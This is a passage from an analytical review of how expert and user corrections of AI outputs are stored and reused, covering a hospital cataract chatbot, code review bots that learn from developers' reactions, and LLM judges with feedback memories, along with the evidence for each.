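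| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to experts | 1,268 | 529 |
| "I don't know" replies | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| Approved, where an expert gave a verdict | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| Verification never completed | 1.3% | 25.1% |
| Rejected substantive answers whose correction the senior surgeon approved for reuse | 78 of 112 | 25 of 62 |

Verification was never completed for 149 answers, 133 of which were logistical. In 18 cases, an expert marked the answer as wrong but never sent a correction, even though the patient had been told to wait for one.

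Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to the experts' incentives. The answer to "When is my surgery?" is useless to the next patient, so it can't go into a shared knowledge base, and writing it saves no work later. During the pilot, the senior surgeon had warned that highly personalised answers would add little to the knowledge base and could put experts off using the bot.

Most of the neglected logistical questions came on the day before surgery, when patients kept asking about the next day's schedule. The hospital was supposed to phone them that day anyway, so a simpler explanation that also fits the logs is that busy coordinators left the questions to the phone call. Sachdeva and colleagues did not interview the experts, so the incentive explanation remains a reasonable guess. Interviews or a trial that credited coordinators for every answer could test it.

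Some people were left without help. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital, got no useful answer, and tapped nine suggested questions looking for one. The consequences could be much worse in other settings. A pharmacist who reviews answers to shorten next month's queue has little reason to spend ten minutes on a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, even though that patient may most need an expert, because the correction may never apply to anyone else.

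Sachdeva and colleagues suggest connecting the bot to the hospital's patient records, which would let it answer many of these questions itself. This would raise privacy problems, and some users in the pilot were glad that the bot had no access to the records. A service can at least show when experts have not reviewed an answer. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for users of a supercomputer. If no reviewer responds to a chatbot's diagnosis, the system records it as uncertain and never counts it as approved.

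### Ten days or two weeks

CataractBot told one patient that a head bath, which includes washing the hair, was safe ten days after surgery. One surgeon approved this answer, but another corrected it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the correction to the knowledge base. After that, the bot's answers varied between "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days", and the doctors kept correcting them to suit their own preferences.

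Most of the senior surgeon's factual corrections were of this kind. For example, an operating surgeon advised waiting a month before using a sewing machine, and the senior surgeon changed it to about three weeks. Neither is clearly wrong. *Editing with AI* also found that doctors often edited sound but generic answers to fit local practice. An answer may therefore be rejected only because a different doctor read it, so the approval rate is a poor measure of accuracy in these cases.

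Such a correction applies only to one surgeon's patients. The wording of a patient's question doesn't indicate this limit, so an embedding of the question can't capture it. But the service already has a record of which surgeon is operating on each patient. Sachdeva and colleagues propose giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base, or storing standard answers with blanks for each doctor to fill in.

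The blanks look better than separate stores, though the deployment tested neither. With four operating surgeons, fully separate stores would keep each correction from most of the patients it could help, even though the surgeons agree on many corrections. With a blank, everyone would share the sentence about washing hair, and only the number of days would differ.

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a different way of settling disagreements. The chatbot runs on the same software and serves community health workers in Rajasthan. When it can't answer a question, it asks several nurse-midwives and adopts the most common reply. If there is a tie, or fewer than three relevant replies, it asks more nurse-midwives. Doctors on the research team approve what enters the knowledge base.

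A vote makes sense when a question has a right answer that any one nurse-midwife might not know. It wouldn't help with the head bath question, because a majority favoring two weeks wouldn't make ten days wrong, and a patient would still receive advice that her own surgeon disagrees with.

ASHABot saves expert time by consulting the nurse-midwives only about questions it can't answer, so they don't review the answers it does give. In a trial before the launch, test users judged 9 of its 299 substantive answers inaccurate and another 17 incomplete, and the nurse-midwives would not have seen any of these under this arrangement. The nurse-midwives still worried about the extra work and about being held accountable for what they wrote. The senior surgeon at Sankara similarly felt that doctors had to write like lawyers. Reuse gives them more reason to worry, because hundreds of people can receive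 as advice a remark that was meant for one person.

The knowledge base also accumulated several entries for the same question, some of them contradictory. The senior surgeon judged each addition without a clear view of the existing entries, and saw some questions again after rejecting them. Since GPT-4 receives only three passages per question, two versions of the same advice can displace a more useful passage. Vigil, an on-call support agent described in *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), maintains its store of support analysts' answers more actively, revising existing entries and deleting those that could mislead later answers.

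Editing an answer for reuse can also change its scope. The senior surgeon edited about half of the approved answers. Some edits replaced a date, a time or a staff member's name with a general term, because the answer would otherwise be useless to anyone else. One operating doctor had written that a patient could read after surgery "if comfortable with existing glasses", and the senior surgeon removed the condition. This edit made the advice easier to follow but extended it to people who can't yet see well enough to read.

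### Corrections from users

A company without experts to check its chatbot's answers can still use complaints from users. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes FLARE, a system developed at Intel that turns free-text complaints into stored corrections without anyone approving them.

A language model first uses the conversation to fill in what a user's comment leaves out. For example, it expands "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" into a statement that Donald Trump is the president of the United States as of 2025. It then separates factual corrections from style guidelines, such as advice to include more detail, and stores both with a tidied version of the user's question. GPT-4o merges entries that repeat or contradict one another. When a new question arrives, the system compares its embedding with those of the stored questions and retrieves the ones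 with a similarity above 0.85. The factual corrections go into the material the model answers from, and the style guidelines go into its instructions.

Pelc and colleagues tested FLARE on three sets of questions, with a language model scoring most of the answers. On questions about fictional dialogues, the average score rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5. The feedback for those questions came from answers generated with the full text, so this result mainly confirmed that the program worked. People wrote the feedback for another set of 30 questions about recent events, on which the average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91.

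The third test is closest to ordinary use. It used 210 comments, collected over a year, from users who had clicked "dislike" in an internal Intel service on wireless technology. FLARE retrieved relevant feedback for 76 of 80 questions (95%) but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer used only two of three models, but FLARE still listed all three. By contrast, when Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 corrections in CataractBot, GPT-4 had included all of them in its revised answers. That task was easier because each correction was about the answer being revised.

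The test behind the 95% figure also favored FLARE, because the researchers made the questions by rewording ones that already had feedback, so each had a relevant comment to find. The test doesn't measure how many new questions would have a match or how often FLARE would retrieve a comment that didn't apply.

The FLARE study does not show that expert critiques transfer. Some of the users may have known a great deal about wireless technology, but the paper doesn't give their credentials, and FLARE gives every comment equal weight regardless of its age or its author's expertise. If two users disagree, GPT-4o has to resolve the conflict without information about their expertise. Pelc and colleagues plan to account for users' expertise and the age of comments in later versions.

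*Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customer support teams at several companies. It also starts with users' complaints, but someone at the company who is responsible for its knowledge base normally approves each correction. These knowledge bases typically contain about 450,000 documents, so a search can easily miss a new correction. The system therefore drafts the correction, searches for it using several versions of the original question, and rewrites it if the search fails to find it. In a test on 110 real past questions related to the corrections, this raised the share that retrieved the right correction from 52.3% to 77.3%.

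Hazoom and colleagues also tried 1,400 random questions from the same customers. Only 20 retrieved one of the new corrections, and a manual check showed that all 20 matches were on the right subject. In the coverage formula, q was therefore 1.4% and p was close to 1, although 20 matches are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. The low q suggests that a store of corrections must be large, or concentrate on very common questions, to affect many answers.

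They also ran a controlled experiment in the live service, which the CataractBot study did not do, and report that the corrections made users more satisfied with the answers. A controlled comparison is better evidence that corrections caused an improvement than a rise over time without a comparison group, though satisfied users may still have received wrong answers.

Reusing corrections can raise average accuracy while making answers to a small group of questions much worse. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tests a system that turns corrections into reusable rules for deriving facts from clinical trials. The researchers simulated the corrections from reference answers instead of collecting them from clinicians. In one test, the system learned from corrections on half of the trials, and the share of correct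 values for the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. But in the main test, the system applied a rule learned from a neighbouring group of questions to 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, a class of drugs used in cancer and eye disease, and its score on those questions fell from 100% to 5.9%.

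## Code review tools that learn from developers' responses, 2024 to 2026

Software teams routinely correct AI output as part of their work. Before a change enters a shared program, its author submits it as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it. At many companies, a language model now comments too. Developers respond to a model's comment by changing the code, ignoring the comment, clicking thumbs up or down, or explaining why the comment is wrong. A review tool can store these responses and use them when it reviews later pull requests.

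The developers who respond know the code well, so they count as experts here. But many of them wrote the change under review and want it approved, whereas the surgeons who corrected CataractBot had no such stake in its answers. Much of the feedback also lacks the detail of a critique, since no one can tell from a thumbs-down what is wrong or why.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit that had received replies from developers in 239 open-source projects. The developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects received a reply, so the rejection rate for all of them could be quite different. Some of the rejected comments were wrong, redundant or out of scope, while others conflicted with how the team liked to work. Objections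 based on a team's preferences may not apply to other teams.

### Blocking comments that resemble rejected ones

Greptile sells a review bot that at first commented far too much. In a post based on a talk from December 2024, Greptile classifies 19% of the bot's early comments as good, 2% as incorrect and 79% as nits, which were true remarks that the developer didn't care about. Telling the model to leave out nits also removed important comments. Showing it examples of good and bad comments made it worse, and a model's ratings of each comment's severity were almost random.

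A filter based on developers' reactions worked better. For each team, Greptile stores embeddings of past comments that developers voted down and of those they voted up or acted on. Let D be the number of downvoted comments whose cosine similarity to a new comment exceeds a set threshold, and U the same count for the well-received ones. The filter

blocks the comment if D ≥ 3 and U < 3

and otherwise lets it through. One downvote is therefore not enough to suppress a type of comment, and a type that divides the team stays visible.

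Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers addressed before merging rose from 19% to over 55%. Greptile had no control group, but the rise was so large and quick that the filter probably caused much of it. How many useful comments the filter blocked can't be determined from these percentages. If the bot had previously posted 100 comments, of which developers addressed 19, the filter could reach 55% by blocking about 65 ignored comments. It could also reach 55% by blocking about 74 comments, including a quarter of the 19 useful ones.

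The filter compares comments but not the code they refer to. The comment "This value may be missing" could be a nuisance on three changes and a serious warning on a fourth. If the filter blocks the fourth comment, no developer sees it, so nobody can object that it was wrongly blocked.

Atlassian trains a model to filter comments in its review tool, Rovo Dev. The model learned from more than 53,000 of the tool's comments, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line it was about. It scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and the tool posts those above a threshold. Like Greptile's filter, the model uses only the comment's text.

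Atlassian credits the ranker with helping to raise the resolution rate, the share of comments that lead to a code change, to between 40% and 45%. When the company extended the tool from a few repositories (collections of code) to all of its own, the rate fell from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after Atlassian retrained the ranker on 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. The first teams' reactions were evidently a poor guide to what other teams would want. But when Atlassian switched the model that writes the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, the rate barely changed, although the ranker had been trained only on GPT-4o's comments. The feedback seems to have transferred better between models than between groups of teams.

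### Storing the reason

CodeRabbit stores developers' explanations instead of their votes. Writing for the company in *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning*, Loker (2025) argues that a thumbs-up doesn't show what was good about a comment, and that a model rewarded for approval learns to please. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a compromise in which a language model rewrites developers' votes and remarks as one-sentence critiques for training an LLM judge. The model also grades each piece of feedback from 0 to 5, giving high marks to feedback that identifies the specific problem.

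In an example from CodeRabbit's documentation, the tool recommends nested try-catch blocks, which handle errors, in code that checks users' logins. A developer replies that these make the code harder to debug and that the team prefers to return early with specific error codes. CodeRabbit turns the reply into an instruction that begins "In authentication middleware" and saves it with the file name, the pull request and the developer's name. The instruction is a guideline that a model has drawn from one human critique, and it keeps the developer's limit on where it applies.

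In CodeRabbit, an instruction created during a pull request applies only to that pull request until the team merges it. After that, if the instruction is tied to certain file names, CodeRabbit first checks whether a new change touches a matching file, then whether the instruction is relevant. For private code, CodeRabbit uses instructions from the whole organisation by default. Its documentation warns that advice about errors in Python could then affect reviews of a React web interface. Teams can prevent this by restricting instructions to one repository.

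New CodeRabbit instructions take effect without approval. Teams can set a delay of up to 30 days, during which an administrator can reject an instruction, but it takes effect if nobody does. At Sankara Eye Hospital, by contrast, the senior surgeon had to approve everything before it entered the knowledge base. CodeRabbit lets teams read, edit and delete every instruction, and recommends checking for outdated or contradictory ones each quarter.

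Neither Loker nor the documentation gives data on whether the instructions improve reviews. Lin and colleagues found that developers had accepted a growing share of CodeRabbit's comments since its release in 2023, but did not try to separate the effect of stored instructions from that of better models.

### Promoting and retiring rules

Bugbot, a code review tool from the code editor company Cursor, has been able to write its own rules since spring 2026. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it draws them from developers' votes on its comments, their replies, and human reviewers' comments on problems it missed. Bugbot evaluates each candidate rule against incoming pull requests and starts using it in reviews if enough evidence supports it. It can later disable the rule if developers keep reacting badly.

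Zhao reports that more than 110,000 repositories had turned learning on and that Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. That is fewer than one rule for every two repositories, so most repositories probably had none. The announcement also puts Bugbot's resolution rate at 78.13%, the highest of six products compared, but this can't be credited to learned rules. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, had already reported a rise from 52% to over 70% before the feature came out, and Zhao attributes the earlier improvements entirely to offline experiments. Neither post includes a comparison of Bugbot with and without the rules.

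A copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that teams can limit a Bugbot rule to certain folders and see what share of its findings developers accepted. That share is a sensible check on a rule that makes Bugbot look for something, but a rule that makes it stop reporting something produces no findings to accept or reject. A bad rule of the second kind may stay in place until a human reviewer points out what Bugbot left out.

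Such counts can mislead even for rules that do produce comments. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied Kleene, an internal tool they built at GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company. Kleene's rules come from human reviewers' comments on their colleagues' code, so the feedback comes from experts but is not about AI output. To avoid storing points a model would already make unaided, Kleene has a model review the old change without seeing the human comment. It is designed to keep the comment only if the model fails to make the same point in up to three attempts.

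Over 65 days, 464 rules had a chance to be useful. The reviewing model cited 259 of them, 195 produced a comment that the model did not withhold, and 94 produced one that led to a recorded code change. Asada and colleagues examined 12 rules closely. Later comments had relied on 56 separate clauses in these rules, of which only two were explicit in the original human comments. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no counterpart for the other 16. For example, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of IDs in a request. The model that wrote the rule added its own argument that the work grows with every element. Two months later, a comment about notifications inside a loop relied on that argument, and a developer fixed the code.

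Asada and colleagues also compared reviews made with and without stored feedback, a test that the commercial tools lack. They constructed 20 code changes around five rules and had Claude Opus 5 review each one with no stored feedback, with the original human comments, or with the rule. The model should have raised the problem in ten of the changes but not in the other ten, where either the situation the rule describes was absent or an exception applied. One of the researchers graded the reviews without being told which feedback, if any, the model had seen.

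| Feedback supplied | Problem raised correctly (of 10) | Unwanted request, situation absent (of 5) | Unwanted request, exception applies (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original human comments | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The original comments accounted for most of the improvement. The rules did better by two cases, which could be chance. After seeing one reviewer ask a colleague to write "opportunity" out in full, the model objected to other abbreviated names in new code. But where an exception applied, the model made four unwanted requests with the original comments, two with the rules, which stated their exceptions, and one with no feedback. These numbers are very small, and the researchers built the cases with the rules in view, which may favour the rules.

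### Retrieving earlier reviews

Atlassian has also tried giving its tool the earlier reviews themselves. *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes using the task description linked to a pull request to search for similar past tasks in the same repository. The model then receives the old code change and its review discussion.

In a trial on customers' pull requests in March 2026, developers resolved 31.92% of the tool's comments when the model had neither the old code changes nor the discussions, 36.86% when it had the code changes, and 41.90% when it had both. The discussions, which contain the feedback, therefore added about five percentage points. The tool posted slightly fewer comments per review with both than with neither (2.11 against 2.28), but developers resolved more comments per review (about 0.88 against 0.73). So the gain didn't come simply from posting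 less, as it could have with Greptile's filter.

The groups may not be comparable, though. The 41.90% comes from 875 reviews that received both kinds of material, and the 31.92% comes from 7,777 control reviews. Atlassian doesn't say whether it limited the control reviews to pull requests that resembled earlier ones. Changes that resemble earlier work may be more routine, and comments on them may be easier to act on. A fairer test would run the search for both groups and withhold the results from the control group.

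Few pull requests had a match. In an earlier trial inside Atlassian, only 270 of about 3,000 reviews had a linked task, and the search found a match for 34 of the 120 in the test group. That suggests a q of roughly 2.5% in the coverage formula. Also searching other repositories raised matches in an offline test from 220 to 245. But the additional reviews referred to files and frameworks that the new code didn't use, the improvement in quality was no longer statistically significant, and Atlassian dropped the idea.

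### What a resolved comment shows

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of Atlassian's tool in over 1,900 of the company's repositories, where the tool wrote more than 54,000 comments. In mid-July 2025, developers resolved 38.70% of the tool's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of reusing feedback. The model that wrote the comments used no past reviews, and only the ranker had learned from developers' responses. The live study never compared the tool with a version that lacked the ranker. An offline test did, and the paper reports that the ranker raised the share of comments matching a human reviewer's in location and meaning by 15 percentage points. But the paper also puts that share at 4% with the ranker in place, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-point increase.

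A resolved comment may still be wrong. Atlassian counts a comment as resolved if the line it refers to later changes, but the author may have changed that line for another reason. Cursor uses a stricter test, in which a language model judges whether the author fixed the reported bug, but developers can also follow a pointless suggestion because that takes less time than arguing. A team in a hurry may also leave a real fault unfixed. Zhao treats every unresolved Bugbot finding as a false positive, but by that standard, more than half of the human reviewers' comments at Atlassian would be false positives too.

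Loker expects a review tool trained on developers' approval to nitpick formatting, because nobody argues with such comments, and to bury concerns about software design. He considers developers' actions harder to manipulate than their votes, which is probably true. But a tool that learns from which comments developers resolve may still favor those that are easy to act on, because a small formatting fix counts as a resolution just as a redesign does.

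Lin and colleagues suggest predicting which comments developers will reject and holding those back. Their best method scored 76% on F1, which combines precision and recall. If this is the score for identifying rejected comments, it is only slightly better than predicting rejection for every comment, which would score 72% on their data. Such a filter would hold back many comments that developers would have accepted.

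### Counting missed bugs

Measuring what a reviewer misses requires a list of bugs that people found by other means. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, compiled one from bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that contained it. On 1,000 open-source pull requests, the five highest-ranked comments from the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. The model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Models did much worse on 800 pull requests from one company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the project to find. A store of past reviews might supply some of that knowledge.

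*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives a far lower estimate, using different bugs and reviewers. The strongest systems tested found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. In Cursor's comparison, developers resolved 30.93% of Gemini Code Assist's comments. The two figures come from different code, but they illustrate that developers' responses to a tool's comments give little information about the bugs it misses.

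Neither study tested a tool that had learned from a team's responses, so the number of real bugs that learned filters hide is still unknown. A company could easily find out by building a similar set of bugs from its own repositories, as Yang and colleagues recommend, and running its reviewer on them with the filter on and off.

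## Automated judges that consult past expert critiques, 2023 to 2026

Greptile's filter uses only how developers reacted to similar comments, while an LLM judge can also use the reasons they gave. Like a reward model, an LLM judge can assess every output, which no team of experts could do, so coverage depends only on how often the judge is right.

Without help, however, a judge applies general standards, while experts apply their organization's own. In one of Databricks' examples, a customer complains about being charged twice. A support bot explains the cause and promises to reverse one charge within 5 to 7 business days. A judge approves the reply because it answers the question and gives a date. The company's expert rejects it as too cold and says it should open with reassurance and close with an offer of support. Even a more capable judge might not predict that preference.

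Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found on seven benchmarks that the information a judge was given mattered more than which of three models did the judging, although the models' prices differed at least tenfold. On two kinds of task, when a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't been given the material the answers had to respect, including constraints, the final answers were worse than the originals. Such constraints are different from expert critiques, but a judge also needs to see a company's house rules.

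### Deciding by precedent

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed guiding AI systems with decided cases, much as courts follow precedent, and described how to build a collection of such cases. They gathered 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, and asked 20 legal experts which facts would change the kind of answer it should give. For a question from the owner of a mobile game that collects users' data, the experts named facts such as the states where the company operates and whether any players are children. GPT-4 then writes versions of the question that differ in one of these facts, and members of the public rate possible answers to each version.

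In this scheme, experts decide which facts matter and the public decides what is acceptable. The variations could help mark where a judgement stops applying, as C3PO's near-scope prompts do. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the cases improved a model's answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) later explained that the idea is appealing because people may agree about a particular case even when they can't agree on a principle.

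Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a judge that uses past decisions to decide whether to remove a Reddit comment or how toxic a social media post is. A program retrieves the 15 past decisions whose embeddings are closest to the new item's. A language model then decides separately whether each one is a precedent or differs in some critical respect. The program derives the verdict from the precedents, so the model can't overrule them. In four of five groups, this method was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate than giving the model written rules. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, the 10.6-point difference was not statistically significant.

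The past decisions came from Reddit communities and crowd workers and had no comments, so the experiment shows that verdicts can be reused but did not test critiques. It also suggests that precedents help more when they are binding. In a second version, people chose the precedents, and in the same four groups, verdicts derived from their choices were again more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. But when these people read the same cases and gave their own verdicts, they were not significantly more accurate in those groups than people with written rules. Later systems usually show a judge some old cases and let it decide. Chen and Zhang did not try this with a language model because the cases wouldn't all fit into its prompt.

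### How MemAlign works

Databricks offers MemAlign through MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications. The tool learns from outputs on which both the judge and a person have given a verdict, preferably with a comment from the person. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* recommends at least ten such outputs, of which at least 30% should be good and at least 30% bad. MemAlign then works in four steps:

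1. A language model draws general guidelines from the comments, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language." MemAlign adds them to the judge's instructions, where anyone can read them.
2. It stores reviewed outputs as cases, especially those the judge got wrong.
3. For each new output, it gives the judge all the guidelines and the five cases with the closest embeddings.
4. If someone identifies a piece of feedback as outdated or mistaken, it removes what it learned from that feedback.

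The third step differs from Chen and Zhang's method, in which a model first rejects the cases that don't apply. MemAlign supplies the five nearest cases even if none is very near, and the judge must decide which to ignore.

The fourth step depends on someone noticing that a comment is out of date. The example program in MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* removes feedback that is already tagged "outdated". Neither Databricks nor MLflow reports testing whether a judge behaves as if it had never received a comment once that comment is deleted.

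### Faster than the alternatives, and about as accurate

Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a judge's instructions and keep the versions that agree best with human labels. The datasets covered correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences between two answers, and narrow criteria such as the use of humour. Databricks used 50 examples from each dataset for training and the rest for testing. It ran each experiment three times, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

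Databricks mentions expert annotators for only one dataset, health questions and answers from the company Flo Health that medical experts had assessed on 12 criteria. GPT-4 wrote the comments in Feedback-Collection, the public dataset with the narrow criteria. Databricks used Feedback-Collection for its main comparison of cost and speed and for its tests of MemAlign's separate parts, so those results don't show how well expert comments transfer.

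MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.03 to learn from up to 50 examples, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5 for the prompt optimisers. Learning from 1,000 examples took about a minute and a half. An expert can therefore explain a mistake and check almost at once whether the correction worked. But searching the memory can add 0.8 to 1 second to every later judgement. Over 10,000 judgements, that totals two to three hours, though a company can run many of them at the same time.

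On examples that the judge had already received feedback on, MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimisers tended to level off between 70% and 90%. High accuracy here is useful because experts soon lose patience with a judge that keeps repeating mistakes they have corrected. But the test is easy for a system with a memory, since the nearest stored case may be the example being judged, with the expert's verdict attached.

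On unseen examples, which are the relevant test for reuse, MemAlign did better than the optimisers only on the correctness of answers and was roughly level with them on everything else. Its advantage on new outputs is therefore mostly in speed and cost. Databricks employees ran the comparison, and the company has an interest in the outcome.

Databricks also tested removing the guidelines and the cases separately, using a single criterion, whether an answer correctly interprets an industry's technical terms. Performance fell both times. In another test on the same criterion, comments had a slight advantage over labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed with more examples. Databricks concludes that an expert with time for only a few outputs should explain the verdicts, but that labels alone may be enough once there are many. Ye and Benton found critiques more useful than marks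 even with thousands of examples, but they were training a reward model's weights. Language models wrote the comments in both studies, so neither result settles whether experts' comments are more useful than their labels.

### Nine judges for data science notebooks

Genie Code is a Databricks agent that writes notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) for machine learning tasks such as predicting flight delays. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, by Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, describes nine LLM judges that each grade one aspect of a notebook from 1 to 3. Human experts graded 50 notebooks using the same scoring guides as the judges and gave a short critique explaining each grade.

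Before MemAlign, four of the nine judges were already within 0.10 points of the experts on average. Four others were off by 0.41 to 0.68 points, often because their grades were too high. Nosov and colleagues divided the notebooks into four groups and tested each judge on one group after it had learned from the other three. The table shows the average difference from the experts' grades.

| What the judge grades | Before | Guidelines and cases | Guidelines only |
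|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Use of the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | about 0.27 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.455 |
| Data exploration | 0.407 | 0.537 | not reported |

The first three improvements are large, and Nosov and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. But the samples may be smaller than the full 50 notebooks, because not every aspect applies to every notebook. The reported errors for missing data are consistent with a sample of as few as 19 notebooks, in which case the total error would have fallen from 9 points to 1. The errors for the use of the trained model are consistent with as few as 16. Nosov and colleagues also say they estimated uncertainty by drawing samples of 100 from the 50 notebooks, which would make their confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

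The judge that assessed data exploration became slightly worse, though this could be chance. The experts had disagreed with one another most about data exploration, so their comments gave the judge no consistent standard to learn.

Removing the cases eliminated the whole improvement on missing data and raised the error of the experiment logging judge from 0.062 to 0.396. Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to do little good because, with only 50 very varied notebooks, the nearest ones might not be similar. Without cases, the guidelines that a model had drawn from expert comments made a nearly perfect judge much worse. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* also found that cases mattered more than guidelines. Nosov and colleagues conclude that both are essential, but they never tested cases without guidelines.

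They also didn't test simpler remedies. A judge that is too generous might improve with instructions to be stricter or a more detailed scoring guide. Because one agent wrote all the notebooks, the same faults probably recurred often, and the judges might do worse on notebooks by people or another agent.

### Legal experts and Chinese content rules

In September 2026, Cui, Fang and colleagues applied a similar method to the law in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. They put 2,303 questions to 20 language models. Three LLM judges decided by majority whether each answer complied with Chinese content rules and whether the model had refused to answer. At least two legal experts reviewed and corrected a sample of the verdicts on which the judges disagreed.

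In one case, a user asks how a public relations team could use false information to damage a company's reputation. The tested model declines to give instructions but explains how such campaigns work and how to recognise them. A judge labelled this a refusal. An expert objected that analysing the subject from an academic and defensive point of view is not a refusal. Another language model, from DeepSeek, turned the objection into a general rule and a worked example. The system checks each new rule for conflicts with existing ones before adding it to the judge's instructions. This check is a sensible addition to MemAlign's design, but Cui and colleagues don't report how many conflicts it found or missed.

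A third memory holds borderline cases. When an expert wrote only "Hard to say" about an answer, the system stored the case there instead of storing a rule or worked example. This is better than forcing a verdict. However, the stored entry also describes the answer as objective and the original objection as "unclear or too harsh", neither of which the expert wrote. A judge that reads the entry later may be more lenient because of it.

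Three legal experts labelled a separate set of 249 questions and answers to test the judges. By majority vote, they found 22 violations. This count and those in the table are inferred from the published rates.

| Judge | Violations found (of 22) | False alarms (of 227) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano without memory | 13 | 5 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano with 50 pieces of feedback | 18 | 7 | 95.6% |
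| Three judges with memory | 21 | 2 | 98.8% |

Adding the memory barely changes accuracy, but a judge that approved everything would already be 91.2% accurate. The number of violations found is more informative. It rose by five, but so did false alarms, by two. This is encouraging for 50 expert corrections, though five answers are not many. Cui and colleagues didn't test three judges without memory, so it isn't clear how much of the last improvement came from voting alone.

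Experts see only the cases on which the judges disagree, so they cannot correct a mistake that all three judges make. Such mistakes could be common, since Yue and Vance's judges shared the same doubts about former states. The experts also disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A majority vote turns these differences into a single standard, which the judges then apply to every answer.

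### Annotations that stay with their prompt

A judge can avoid most misuses of past comments by consulting them only when the same prompt comes up again. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf. Such an agent may reveal private information from the user's email or calendar, or leave out something the recipient needs. The dataset contains 1,350 invented situations, each with two possible messages. Annotators marked what each message leaked or omitted, chose the better one and explained why. When a model writes a new message for one of these situations, the judge reads the annotations for that situation before assessing the message.

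The 599 annotators were crowd workers. Tamber and colleagues argue that people's judgements partly define what counts as a breach of privacy, which makes ordinary people a reasonable authority on privacy, though not on drug doses.

When four judges had the annotations, their average agreement with one another about leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on a version of kappa for two raters. This doesn't prove that they became more accurate, because judges that read the same annotations may copy the same mistakes. Tamber and colleagues therefore also labelled 30 situations carefully themselves. In the closest test of reuse, the judge received annotations of one message and assessed the other. Its agreement with the researchers' labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 on leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 on omissions. These gains do reflect reuse, but they are much smaller than the rise in agreement between judges.

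The method is narrow because it has comments only on situations that someone has already annotated. It could help the pharmacist check how a new version of the chatbot answers the daughter's original question, but not how it answers the 68-year-old man. It suits tests and training, where developers reuse the same prompts.

Tamber and colleagues also used the annotations to train small agents, comparing the annotation-reading judge with a reward model trained on the annotations from all the training situations. The reward model generalised to new situations, where its best version predicted people's verdict on a pair of messages 83% of the time, compared with 52% before training. But the agents trained with it withheld too much information. After training with the reward model, 26.1% of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B's messages neither leaked nor omitted anything, compared with 32.6% after training with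 the annotation-reading judge and 19.1% before training.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the reward model was not trained on the labels for omissions or the written explanations. The judges that scored the finished agents also used annotations, which may have favoured agents trained in the same way.

### Training the judge on people's verdicts and reasons

Other methods train the judge instead of giving it a memory. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on pairs of answers. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer and explained the choice in a sentence or two. The paper doesn't describe the annotators as experts.

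The same model plays teacher and student, as in *Memento No More*. The teacher reads the annotator's explanation z and the student doesn't. At each position t in the student's written judgement, training reduces

KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, z))

where sₜ is the question, the two answers and the judgement so far. The student thus learns to raise the criteria that an annotator would have raised. If the annotator found an answer difficult to read, for example, the teacher becomes almost certain to name readability as a criterion.

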